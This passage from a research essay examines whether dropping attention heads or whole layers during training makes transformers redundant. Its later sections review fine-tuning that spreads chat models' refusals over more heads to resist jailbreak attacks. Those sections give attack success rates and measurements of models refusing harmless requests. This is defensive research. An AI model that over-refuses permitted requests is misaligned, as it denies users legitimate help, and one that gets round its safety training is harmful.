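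In language modelling, the same method made the results worse. Peng and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Dropping a random head gave a perplexity of 19.26, compared with a previously published 19.03. A version that learned which heads to favour for each input did better, with a perplexity of 18.71 and a BLEU score of 28.4 on English-to-German translation. In these experiments, encouraging heads to specialise by input worked better than training them to be redundant.

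The speech recognition results are more favourable. Zhang and colleagues also kept ordinary dropout at 0.1 throughout, which avoids the problem with DropHead's comparison. On telephone conversations, dropping each head with probability 1/8 lowered the word error rate from 9.0% to 8.6%, and two other random seeds gave similar improvements. On meeting recordings, dropping each head with probability 0.1 lowered it from 25.8% to 24.6%.

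### Effects on the heads themselves

Removing heads after training tells us more about redundancy than accuracy does, because head dropout could improve accuracy by reducing overfitting without making heads alike. Zhou and colleagues found the head in each layer whose removal lowered BLEU most, then averaged those losses across layers. The average loss fell from 1.05 in the baseline to 0.70 with scheduled DropHead for encoder-to-decoder heads, from 0.47 to 0.28 for heads within the encoder, and from 0.32 to 0.25 for heads within the decoder.

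These smaller losses fit the prediction that heads will share work, but they do not show how they share it. The other heads might partly duplicate the dominant head or act as backups for it. Some of the dominant head's jobs might also have moved to other heads that now do them alone.

Zhou and colleagues also pruned heads in order of importance, using a score from Michel and colleagues. The score measures how strongly the loss *L* responds to a small change in a head's mask value, averaged over examples *x*:

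$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

In the pruning curves, DropHead models kept more of their translation quality as heads were removed, and the schedule improved this further. Head dropout evidently made the heads easier to prune, even though its purpose was to make more of them useful. Both effects are possible if several heads do useful work but can compensate for one another's removal.

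Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, tested a related method called HeadMask. They suspected that some heads happen to receive more useful updates early in training, so the model comes to depend on them and the other heads learn too little. Masking almost half of the 144 heads in their translation models made little difference.

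HeadMask turns off 18 of the 144 heads for each batch of training examples. One version chooses the heads at random. The other chooses those with the highest importance scores, which it calculates with an extra pass through the model before each update. The table compares both versions with ordinary training on translation into English.

| Source language | BLEU: no masking | BLEU: random | BLEU: most important | Variance: no masking | Variance: random | Variance: most important |
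|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (average of three tests) | 44.39 | 45.08 | 44.76 | 77 | 33 | 9 |
| Romanian | 32.17 | 32.85 | 32.95 | 553 | 256 | 73 |
| Vietnamese | 26.49 | 26.85 | 26.36 | 101 | 48 | 14 |
| Turkish | 17.29 | 17.56 | 17.48 | 1,768 | 901 | 189 |

The variance columns show how unequal the heads' importance scores were. Random masking roughly halved the variance, and masking the most important heads cut it by more than 85%. But random masking produced better translations for three of the four languages. More equal scores therefore can't fully explain the improvement. Sun and colleagues suggested that always masking the most important heads may be too harsh and restrict the model.

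Equal importance also doesn't imply redundancy, since eight heads with separate and equally necessary functions would have equal scores. The average score is better evidence of redundancy. It fell in all four languages with random masking, for example from 27.15 to 19.62 for Chinese, which suggests that the typical head became less necessary. This evidence is indirect, because anything that changes the overall size of the gradients would also change the scores.

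Sun and colleagues then trained models with 18, 36 or 54 heads masked and removed heads from them, starting with the most important. Models trained with more heads masked withstood these removals better. This is consistent with Morcos and colleagues' argument that a model makes only as many copies as its training requires.

The sharing still seems to have been incomplete. Peng and colleagues trained their English-to-German model with one random head missing from each layer, then tested it under the same condition, with the same scaling. BLEU fell from 26.6 with all heads to an average of 25.8 with one missing per layer. In the toy calculation, eight equal duplicates would lose nothing, so the real heads must still have had partly different functions, even though the model had been trained without each of them at times.

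Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that heads became more alike. They compared attention patterns within each layer of two speech recognition models, one trained normally and one with heads dropped at a rate of 0.1. The average cosine similarity between patterns was higher in the model trained with dropped heads. They took this to mean that every head had learned the most essential patterns but could still encode additional information of its own.

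This fits copying better than heads learning unrelated new jobs. Learning unrelated jobs should have made their attention patterns less alike. In earlier speech models, Zhang and colleagues had found many heads that attended almost entirely to their own position and seemed to do little. Those heads already resemble one another, so different jobs would probably have lowered the average similarity. However, the comparison covers only the heads' attention patterns, not their outputs.

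### Pretrained and newer language models

Head dropout may help less if a model has already learned to rely on certain heads. Zhou and colleagues tested scheduled DropHead on seven text classification tasks, both when fine-tuning BERT and when training a smaller transformer from scratch. It raised accuracy by an average of about 0.4 percentage points for BERT and 0.8 for the model trained from scratch. They suggested that BERT's dominant heads had already formed during pretraining, though BERT also had less room to improve. They left pretraining with DropHead to future work.

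Researchers are now less likely to run that experiment by default. The largest translation models above had about 200 million parameters and trained on the same sentences many times, so overfitting was a real concern. Current language models are far larger, and training in a single pass over the data has removed most of that concern. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) argues for bringing dropout back to pretraining, but dropping whole layers instead of heads.

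Small gains in older models also often fail to carry over to newer ones. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, retested a set of published changes to the transformer under identical training conditions. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two gave improvements that survived a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and one of them failed to train stably at 3 billion. The study did not test head dropout, because it covered only changes proposed after an earlier comparison in 2021. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that head dropout's gains of half a BLEU point in 2020 would reappear in a modern language model.

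Head dropout has returned in safety fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses it to make chat models' refusals depend on more heads. Pretraining has already shaped the heads by this stage, so such fine-tuning can't show how head dropout would affect them if used from the start of pretraining.

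## What happens when whole layers are dropped instead?

Dropping whole layers at random during training makes a transformer much easier to shorten afterwards. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced the best-known version, LayerDrop, and researchers have since used related methods to train language models with billions of parameters. All the heads in a dropped layer disappear together, so this training should favour copies of a head in different layers over copies within one layer. None of the studies described here tested that prediction, because they measured how well a model works with layers missing but not how much its heads overlap.

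### How LayerDrop works

LayerDrop builds on DropConnect, an older method that sets individual weights to zero at random. If *W* is a matrix of weights and *M* is a mask of zeros and ones of the same size, each training step uses

$$W_d = M \odot W$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. DropConnect draws every entry of *M* separately, which scatters zeros through the matrix and does not necessarily make the model any faster. Fan and colleagues instead divided the weights into groups and gave every weight in a group the same mask value. A group can be a head, a feed-forward matrix or a whole layer, and in LayerDrop it is a layer.

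The model can run without a layer because of the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to its input. If $f_l$ is everything that layer *l* adds, LayerDrop changes the step from one layer to the next to

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \xi_l\, f_l(x_l)$$

where $\xi_l$ is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. When it is 0, the vector $x_l$ passes unchanged to the next layer.

To get a smaller model after training, an engineer chooses which layers to keep. Fan and colleagues usually removed every other layer. They also searched for the best combination on validation data and tried learning a separate drop rate for each layer, but neither method did much better. Removing consecutive layers was harmful, especially when they made up the first or last half of the model. The first and last layers mattered most, because they process the input and prepare the prediction.

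The best drop rate depends on the depth the engineer wants. A model with *N* layers uses *N*(1 − *p*) of them on average during training. Setting this equal to *r*, the number of layers to keep, gives

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{r}{N}$$

Cutting 16 layers to 8 therefore calls for a drop rate of 0.5. Fan and colleagues recommended that rate for very small models but used 0.2 in their main experiments. At 0.2, a 16-layer model runs with eight or fewer layers on only about 7 training steps in 1,000, and with exactly every other layer dropped on about one step in 2.3 million. If it works well at half depth, it must have learned to tolerate missing layers in general.

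### How well the shortened models work

LayerDrop slightly improved the full models. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens, it lowered the perplexity of a 16-layer model from 18.7 to 18.3. A 40-layer model with LayerDrop reached 17.7, though it had 423 million parameters instead of 247 million. LayerDrop also made deeper models easier to train. A translation model with 12 encoder layers failed to train without it but scored 30.2 BLEU with it.

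Fan and colleagues cut a 16-layer model to 8 layers and measured a perplexity of 20.78 on validation text. Fine-tuning the shortened model lowered this only to 20.56, so the remaining layers already worked together almost as well as they could with further training. On text generation tasks, the shortened models also outperformed small models trained from scratch at a range of depths.

The results were more mixed for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The table compares small versions trained from scratch with versions cut from a 12-layer model trained with LayerDrop. All used the same pretraining data and were fine-tuned for each test.

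| Test (score in %) | 6 layers, from scratch | 6 layers, shortened | 3 layers, from scratch | 3 layers, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 82.3 | 82.9 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | 82.5 | 85.3 | 79.4 | 75.1 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 89.7 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Whether a review is positive (SST-2) | 92.1 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 90.5 |

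On average, the shortened model was about 0.9 points better with six layers and about 0.9 points worse with three. The drop rate may explain the difference, since it was 0.2 in training but the formula gives 0.75 for keeping 3 of 12 layers.

Models trained without LayerDrop can perform very poorly when most of their layers are removed. In *Training Flexible Depth Model by Multi-Task Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Xiao and Zhu (2020) ran an ordinary translation model, trained with 12 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers, with only one encoder layer and one decoder layer. It scored 0.14 BLEU, while a model trained at that size scored 30.36.

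Ordinary models lose much less performance when only a few layers are removed. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), removing any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity. The layer-selection method in *SimDiff* (2026) preserved over 91% of Llama-2 7B's performance after a 25% cut. LayerDrop's advantage is therefore clearest when many layers are removed.

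### Dropping layers compared with dropping heads

Fan and colleagues compared dropping different parts of the model on WikiText-103. Dropping heads alone gave worse results than dropping layers or sub-layers, which are the attention and feed-forward halves of a layer. Dropping heads together with layers or sub-layers improved results further. They still chose to drop only layers, partly for simplicity and partly because a layer's heads run in parallel, so removing some saves no time.

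They found little difference between dropping layers and sub-layers, but expected sub-layer dropping to do better in very deep models. *Don't Drop Dropout* reports that layer dropping did slightly better in newer language models. In a 17-layer model with 503 million parameters, the validation loss was 2.170 with layer dropping, 2.174 with sub-layer dropping, and 2.110 with neither. A 17-layer model is not very deep, so this does not refute the prediction. The paper leaves open whether dropping heads would make a model similarly robust.

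### What layer dropping should do to heads

Dropping heads independently encourages them to share a job, because they are unlikely to all disappear at once. With LayerDrop, heads in the same layer always disappear together, so sharing a job within a layer gives no protection. We can apply the earlier calculation to layers by adding up the contributions of each layer's heads. With a drop rate of 0.2 and the remaining outputs scaled up to compensate, the expected squared errors are:

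| How the heads divide the job | Expected error |
|---|---|
| One head does everything | 0.25 |
| Eight heads in one layer do an eighth each | 0.25 |
| Eight heads in eight layers do an eighth each | 0.031 |

The original LayerDrop code does not scale up the remaining layers. That changes the errors but not their order.

Layer dropping also favors the development of backup heads, since a head in a later layer can respond when an earlier one is missing. Suppose head A writes 1, and head C in a later layer writes 1 only when A's layer is absent. Without scaling, the total is wrong only when both layers drop out, so the expected error is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two duplicates in different layers that always write half each would have an error of 0.12. A backup is therefore better than a duplicate in this example, provided C can detect A's absence.

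Jobs that require several layers are especially vulnerable. Induction needs a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one. With one head of each kind, both kinds are present only 64% of the time. Adding a second previous-token head in another early layer raises this to 77%, and also adding a second induction head in another late layer raises it to 92%.

These copies help only if later heads can use whichever earlier copy remains. Wang and colleagues point out that with LayerDrop, a layer may receive its input from any earlier layer, not just the one before it. A head therefore cannot rely on one particular earlier layer. Training should then lead copies in different layers to write their information in the same form, so that a later head can read it from any of them.

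A model could also become robust to missing layers without its heads duplicating one another. Feed-forward blocks could take over some of the missing layers' work, or each layer could make such a small change that removing it has little effect. Good performance with missing layers therefore doesn't by itself show that heads have become redundant.

### Alternatives to random dropping

Wang and colleagues argued that LayerDrop is poorly suited to producing models of many depths. They found that it performed badly when the drop rate in training was far from the fraction of layers removed at test time, and they gave two reasons. First, a model with *D* layers has up to 2^*D* sub-networks, which is too many to train well. Second, most of that training goes to sub-networks that nobody will use. For example, there are 20 ways to keep three layers of six, but the every-other-layer rule uses only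 one.

Their alternative assigns one fixed set of layers to each depth and trains all the depths together as separate tasks. For a translation model with 12 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers, they allowed encoder depths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 and decoder depths of 1, 2, 3 and 6, for a total of 24 combinations. They choose layers spread through the model and aim to use each one about equally often. Every update sums the gradients from all 24 tasks.

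| Average or single setting (BLEU) | Separate models | LayerDrop | Fixed sub-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 24 depths | 34.51 | 34.18 | 34.95 |
| 1 encoder layer, 1 decoder layer | 31.54 | 28.50 | 31.45 |
| 12 encoder layers, 6 decoder layers | 35.74 | 36.23 | 36.22 |

Wang and colleagues' method did best at 20 of the 24 depths, but LayerDrop was slightly better when few layers were missing. They gave LayerDrop the same training budget and trained all three methods on a larger model's translations. However, their method started from a fully trained model and LayerDrop started from scratch, which may explain some of the difference.

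Fixed sub-networks should also require less redundancy among heads than LayerDrop does. LayerDrop can remove any layer, so any important head needs some backup. A model trained with fixed sub-networks only has to handle the layer combinations it will actually use, so it could work when shortened in those ways and still fail when a different layer is missing.

*Nemotron Elastic* (2025) also replaces random dropping with planned cuts. It ranks layers by how much the model's predictions change when each one is removed. Training then favours keeping the highest-ranked layers. The resulting 12-billion-parameter model contains usable models of 9 and 6 billion parameters that can be extracted without further training.

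Another approach trains layers to be alike. Rout, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Depths*, added a penalty that grows when a layer's update to the residual stream differs from the average update. Their method repeats the last update in place of each missing layer. They compared it with LayerDrop on a 12-layer model that classified satellite images of clouds. LayerDrop was slightly more accurate with one to three layers removed, but with eight removed its accuracy was 37.3%, compared with 71.8% for the new method. The penalty also reduced accuracy with all the layers present, to 84.3%, compared with 87.4% for LayerDrop and 88.5% for ordinary training.

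### Layer dropping in large language models

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) adapted layer dropping so that language models could stop at an earlier layer. The drop rate rises from 0 in the first layer to a maximum of 0.1 or 0.2 in the last, which discourages the model from relying on its later layers. An added early-exit loss trains the model to predict the next token from the residual stream after earlier layers. The model can then draft several tokens with its early layers and check them with the remaining layers, which made text generation up to 2.16 times as fast.

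In one experiment, they continued training Llama-2 7B in this way on 52 billion tokens. This reduced its perplexity on Wikipedia after 16 of its 32 layers from 1,900 to 8.12, while its perplexity after all 32 stayed at about 4.3. But on questions that required factual answers, the first 16 layers alone scored about 4%, compared with 23% for the full model. Full-depth performance suffered more in Llama-3 8B, whose score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 60.5%.

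These results cannot be credited to layer dropping alone. In a smaller model, Elhoushi and colleagues found that perplexity at the middle layer rose sharply as ordinary training continued. Layer dropping reduced this rise, but the early-exit loss prevented it. The method may also help useful heads form in earlier layers without copies in later ones, because a model that always keeps its early layers does not have to work without them.

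*Don't Drop Dropout* reports the largest study of layer dropping so far, with more than 2,400 training runs. Dropping every layer at the same rate made the models worse. The best schedule dropped later layers more often and lowered all the drop rates to 0 by the end of training. The table shows the validation loss for the largest models with every layer present and with alternate layers skipped.

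| Model size | Highest drop rate | Loss with all layers | Loss with alternate layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0 | 1.849 | 4.260 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 1.836 | 2.282 |
| 3.9 billion | 0 | 1.732 | 6.446 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 1.745 | 2.129 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 1.663 | 1.991 |

With alternate layers skipped, the 3.9-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of about 630 after ordinary training and about 8 after training with layer dropping. It stayed robust to skipped layers even though no layers were being dropped by the end of training. Layer dropping also cut training computation by 15 to 25%, with little effect on the full model's loss where there was an ordinarily trained model for comparison, which there was not at 8.2 billion parameters.

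In smaller models, the kinds of layer removal a model could tolerate depended on which layers had been dropped during training. Dropping only alternate layers was best for skipping alternate layers after training, but did not help the model stop early. Dropping later layers more often than earlier ones helped more with stopping early and less with skipping alternate layers.

Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy (2025), in *SkipPipe*, found a similar pattern with groups of layers. To speed up training across many machines, they divided a model into stages of consecutive layers and had each batch of text skip some of the stages, though never the first. They trained one 500-million-parameter model to skip 33% of its stages and another to skip none. With half the stages missing at test time, the model trained with skipping had a perplexity of 9.57, compared with 81 for the other.

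The model performed worse when a cut divided a stage. Its perplexity was 9.0 with 33% of its layers missing, all in complete stages, but 9.8 with only 25% missing and one stage cut in half. Blagoev and colleagues suggested that layers within a stage learn to depend on each other. Heads within a layer may do the same under LayerDrop, because they are always present or absent together. If so, a model could perform well without a whole layer but still depend on individual heads within that layer when it is present.

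### Whether heads overlap more

Robustness to missing layers is well established, but these studies did not measure overlap between heads. One way to measure it would be to match each head with the most similar head in another layer, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues did for ordinary models. Even without LayerDrop, the best-matching heads in successive layers of BERT had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, so a LayerDrop model would need to be compared with the same model trained without it. The comparison would need to cover the heads' outputs as well as their attention patterns.

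Removing two layers together provides weaker evidence. If the layers can replace each other, removing both should reduce performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. If they form a chain in which each is useless without the other, removing both should reduce it by about half that sum. *Accordion* (2026), which studies a model that can run some of its layers a second time, reports that the ratio of the joint drop to the sum is 0.47 for layers 10 and 11 and 0.97 for layers 9 and 10. Layers 10 and 11 look more like a chain than substitutes. But *Accordion* notes that the ratio alone can't establish whether layers compensate for each other, which would require measuring how later layers respond to the removal.

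## Does spreading a behaviour over more heads make it more robust?

Training with missing heads or layers makes a model robust to losing them. Developers often care more about whether a model behaves well when its input is unusual or hostile, such as a prompt designed to get a harmful answer from a chat model that would normally refuse. Spreading a behaviour over more heads should protect it when heads go missing, but it protects against hostile prompts only if those prompts act on a few heads at a time. One attempt to spread refusals over more heads was followed by a large drop in harmful answers, but the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the spreading.

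### Why one kind of robustness need not bring the other

Removing one head does not affect the others in its layer, but a hostile prompt changes the input, so it can weaken many heads at once.

Suppose a chat model refuses a harmful request when its heads' contributions towards refusing add up to at least 1. The table shows this total for four versions of the model in three situations: the strongest head is missing, a prompt weakens only the strongest head by 80%, or a prompt weakens every head by 40%.

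| What the heads write | Intact | Strongest head missing | Strongest head weakened | All heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head writes 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ten heads write 0.15 each | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.9 |
| One head writes 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Ten heads write 0.3 each | 3 | 2.7 | 2.76 | 1.8 |

Spreading the work over ten heads keeps the total above 1 when one head is missing or weakened. If the prompt weakens every head equally, spreading the work makes no difference, and only a larger total helps.

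Real prompts fall somewhere between these extremes, and heads that do the same job are likely to have the same weaknesses. Let the strength of each head's signal vary from prompt to prompt with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two heads. The average signal of *n* heads then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the heads vary independently (correlation ρ = 0), using eight heads instead of one cuts the variance by 87.5%. If ρ = 0.8, it cuts the variance by only 17.5%, and no number of extra heads can cut it by more than 20%. Head dropout removes each head independently of the others, so it trains the model for independent variation. Heads that recognised harmful requests from different clues would be less correlated, but head dropout does not specifically reward using different clues. In speech recognition, Zhang and colleagues found that head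 dropout made attention patterns more alike.

Even robustness to random damage varies from one behaviour to another. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) describes tests of 19 transformers with dropout left on after training. With dropout rates of 0.6, accuracy fell by an average of 27 percentage points on memory tasks but only 1 point on reasoning tasks. The difference may be weak evidence of how the models store either ability, because their average scores were about 30 points higher on memory, which left reasoning less room to fall. A version of RoBERTa trained to answer questions lost 24 points with dropout on.

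### Training refusals to depend on more heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, by Chao Huang and colleagues, introduced Attention Head-level Dropout (AHD). The researchers had found that chat models' refusals depended heavily on a small share of their attention heads. They reasoned that refusal would be harder to bypass with a prompt if more heads contributed to it.

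AHD fine-tunes a finished chat model on two sets of examples. The safety set, $D_H$, contains 256 harmful requests, and the ordinary set, $D_B$, contains harmless instructions from a public collection called Alpaca. In both sets the model's own response to each prompt serves as the target, so the safety examples should mostly teach it to go on refusing. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_H}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_1}(y\mid x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_2}(y\mid x)\big]$$

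Here $\pi_{\theta,\beta}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives response *y* to prompt *x* when each head drops out with probability β. The weight α is 0.2, so the ordinary examples count four times as much as the safety examples. The drop rate is 0 for ordinary examples ($\beta_2$) and 0.5 for safety examples ($\beta_1$), so the model is trained to refuse with about half the heads in every layer missing and the outputs of the rest doubled.

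A head dropout rate of 0.5 is high. In the earlier calculation, the penalty for relying on a single head is four times as large at 0.5 as at 0.2, the rate Zhou and colleagues used for translation. Huang and colleagues chose the higher rate because their models had already learned to refuse through a few heads, and they wanted to force the models to spread refusal over more of them.

AHD was tested on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against four published attacks. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. The table also gives scores on the MMLU knowledge test and on a test of over-refusal, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. Each cell shows the original model's result first and the AHD model's second.

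| Model | Harmful answers under attack | MMLU score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 38–100% → 0–0.7% | 46.4% → 45.6% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 74–100% → 0–1.3% | 65.0% → 63.8% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 81–100% → 0–2% | 54.2% → 53.2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 75–100% → 0.7–21% | 69.9% → 70.0% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

The attacks almost stopped working on three of the models, but Qwen-2 still gave harmful answers 21% of the time under one attack and 8% under another. The paper does not explain why Qwen-2 benefited less. General ability changed little. Across seven tests and four models, the largest fall was 2.5 percentage points, for Llama-2 on a set of science questions.

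AHD also made refusals more robust to losing heads. As the researchers removed heads that contributed to refusal, harmful answers increased much more slowly in the AHD models than in the originals. They identified the important heads separately in the original and AHD versions of each model, so the slower increase was not due to removing heads that AHD had made irrelevant.

The share of harmful answers is an imperfect measure of refusal in this test, because a model may be too damaged to give a harmful answer. With 200 heads removed, the original Qwen model replied 46% of the time that it was not sure what the user meant, which the judge would count as harmless. Still, the share of harmful answers rises more slowly in the AHD models, as expected if more heads now contribute to refusal.

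### Whether spreading explains the improvement

AHD gave the models extra safety training and dropped heads during that training. Isolating the effect of dropping heads would require a control with the same fine-tuning but with $\beta_1$ set to 0. The main tables compare AHD only with the original models, and the appendices contain no such control. According to a footnote, drop rates of 0.1 and 0.3 can lead to overfitting and noticeably reduce general ability, but the footnote includes no figures for these rates and does not cover a rate of 0.

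The same control would show whether the small losses in general ability came from AHD or from the limited set of ordinary examples, a question Huang and colleagues raised but could not answer.

Extra training without head dropout might have done little in this case, since the models were learning to repeat their own responses. But other research shows that fine-tuning can greatly reduce harmful answers without dropping any heads. AHD's recipe comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned Llama-2 7B using 256 harmful requests, ordinary instructions from Alpaca and a weight of 0.2.

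Qi and colleagues changed the safety examples instead of dropping heads. They had noticed that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, so a model that has started to comply tends to continue. In about half of their training examples, the response began with harmful text and the model had to learn to break off and refuse. Success rates for three types of attack fell from 37–84% to 1–19% on standard sets of harmful requests, and to under 5% when the model's answer already began with harmful text. These results show that large gains are possible when nothing in the training directly encourages the model to spread the behaviour over more heads. Because the examples differed from AHD's, the results do not show what AHD's examples would achieve without head dropout.

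In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested a different method and included the kind of control that AHD lacks. They collected hostile prompts that sometimes succeeded against a model and trained the model on its own safe responses to them. They trained a control model on the same number of ordinary prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-3 8B, which the AHD experiment also used. "Disguised" prompts are harmless requests that look like attacks.

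| Training | Attack success | Refusal of disguised harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 20–22% |
| Ordinary prompts (control) | 12.8% | 28–32% |
| Hostile prompts | 2.1–3.1% | 74–84% |
| Hostile and disguised harmless prompts | 5.1–7.9% | 30–51% |

Training on safe responses to hostile prompts made the model safer, and the control shows that fine-tuning in general did not. That training also taught the model to refuse almost anything that looked like an attack. Adding harmless prompts that looked like attacks undid much of this over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe.

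AHD did not noticeably increase over-refusal, but this does not show that spreading is better than ordinary safety training in this respect. AHD's over-refusal test used requests on sensitive-sounding topics, whereas Gupta and colleagues used harmless requests written in the style of an attack. A model that had learned to refuse anything resembling an attack could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

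*FalseReject* (2025) gives another example of safety gains without head dropout. Its training data is meant to make models refuse fewer harmless requests, but fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on it also made several attacks less successful. Two of these attacks were variants of one that Huang and colleagues also used.

Head dropout may also have helped by increasing the total signal, independently of how widely that signal was spread. A model that must refuse with half its heads missing benefits from a larger total because the signal then stays above the threshold even when most of the important heads drop out. In the version of the toy example where ten heads write 0.15 each, dropping each head with probability 0.5 and doubling the rest brings the total below 1 in about 17% of draws. If the heads write 0.3 each, this happens in about 1% of draws. AHD therefore rewards a stronger signal as well as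 a more widely shared one, and the stronger signal would protect the model even from a prompt that weakened every head.

Spreading a behaviour over more heads helps most against attacks that weaken only some heads. Huang and colleagues looked at the eight heads that contributed most to refusing each request and found that attacks lowered their combined contribution. Different attacks weakened different heads. The comparison covered only those eight heads, so it can't show whether the others weakened too.

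*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) gives more direct evidence that attacks affect heads selectively. Attacks suppressed one group of safety-related heads, while another group stayed active even when the attack succeeded. This supports part of the case for AHD, because a model might refuse more reliably if the active heads had more influence. It also shows that keeping more heads active is not enough, because the model answered the harmful request even though those heads were still responding to it.

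Spreading refusal over every head may not be best either. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports that when safety training reduces a model's general ability, most of the loss comes from updating a small group of heads. Leaving those heads unchanged greatly reduced the loss without making the model less safe. AHD applies the same drop rate to every layer, partly to avoid tailoring the method to one model. Its loss of general ability was small, but it might do as well or better if it spread refusal over most heads and left a few alone.

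No one appears to have published a replication of AHD by December 2026. The AHD tests used the attacks' published code with the original settings. This allows a fair comparison between the original and fine-tuned models, but a near-zero success rate under those settings does not rule out attacks designed to defeat AHD. The experiment provides good evidence that AHD spreads refusal over more heads and that AHD models resist these four attacks, but much weaker evidence that they resist the attacks because refusal is spread over more heads.

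### Outliers as single points of failure

Even when a behaviour is spread over several heads, they can all depend on a single entry of the residual stream. In trained transformers, a few entries, called outliers or massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical entry. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they usually occur at a single token position and barely change from one input to another.

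The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how a token with outlier (very large) activations produces a key that aligns strongly with many queries. The dot products are then large, so the softmax gives that token most of the attention. A head with no useful information to retrieve can attend to that token, but many heads may come to rely on the same one.

*BERT Busters* (2021) disabled a few outlier dimensions, the positions in the vector where the large values occur, in six models of the BERT family. This significantly disrupted performance, although it changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters, or at most about 110 in a model with 110 million. Four other transformers, including GPT-2, also had outlier dimensions, but the effects of disabling them varied.

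Liu and colleagues note that BERT's outliers formed even though its developers trained it with a dropout rate of 0.1. Dropout might have been expected to prevent them because, in the earlier calculation, its penalty grows with the square of each contribution. The penalty on one contribution of 1,000 is therefore a thousand times the total penalty on a thousand contributions of 1.

One explanation is where BERT applies dropout. *BERT Busters* traces the outliers to unusually large scaling factors and biases in LayerNorm, the step that rescales the vector at the end of each BERT layer. These factors affect the same dimension throughout the model. BERT applies dropout to the output of each attention and feed-forward block before this step, so training never removes the rescaled value. Dropout can make a model robust to the losses it simulates but leave it vulnerable to others. Similarly, dropping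 whole layers during training does not train a model to cope with losing individual heads.

*Dropout and the Outliers* (ICLR 2026) systematically varied the use of dropout across data types, model architectures and optimisation settings, and measured the outliers that formed in activations, weights and attention. Dropout reduced outliers on average but did not eliminate them. The paper calls this paradoxical because many researchers assume that dropout evens out the values in a network.

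Reducing outliers does not necessarily make a model less dependent on them. If an outlier shrinks from 1,000 times the typical value to 300 times, the token that carries it may still attract most of the attention, and removing the outlier may do just as much damage. To test whether dropout reduces this dependence, an experimenter would have to remove the outliers from models trained with and without it and compare how much performance each loses.

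An earlier study suggests a different answer. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained 6-billion-parameter language models from scratch with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. They then quantized the models, which means storing their numbers less precisely to save memory. Outliers, values far larger in magnitude than most, make this difficult. If 8-bit integers have to cover values from −1,000 to 1,000, neighbouring integers represent values about 8 apart, so a typical value of 1 rounds to 0.

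Models trained with more dropout lost more performance when quantized. This suggests that dropout may have made outliers worse, but the evidence is indirect, since dropout could affect quantization in other ways. The model trained with a dropout rate of 0.8 was poor even before quantization, so the comparison between the lower rates is more informative. The two studies may both be right about their own settings, since *Dropout and the Outliers* reports an average over many configurations and the 6-billion-parameter models represent only one type of training.

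Other training choices seem to affect outliers more reliably. Ahmadian and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.1 cut quantization loss from 1.36% to 0.09%. Their most easily quantized models used no dropout, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, lost only about 0.3%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that avoided the usual outliers throughout training on a trillion tokens. Its developers replaced Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, with one that does not favour particular dimensions of the residual stream.

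## Does ordinary dropout cause backup heads?

Language models trained without dropout also compensate for missing attention heads, so dropout is not necessary for the effect. Dropout may still strengthen it, but how much is unknown because no one appears to have published a comparison of backup heads in two models that differ only in dropout.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

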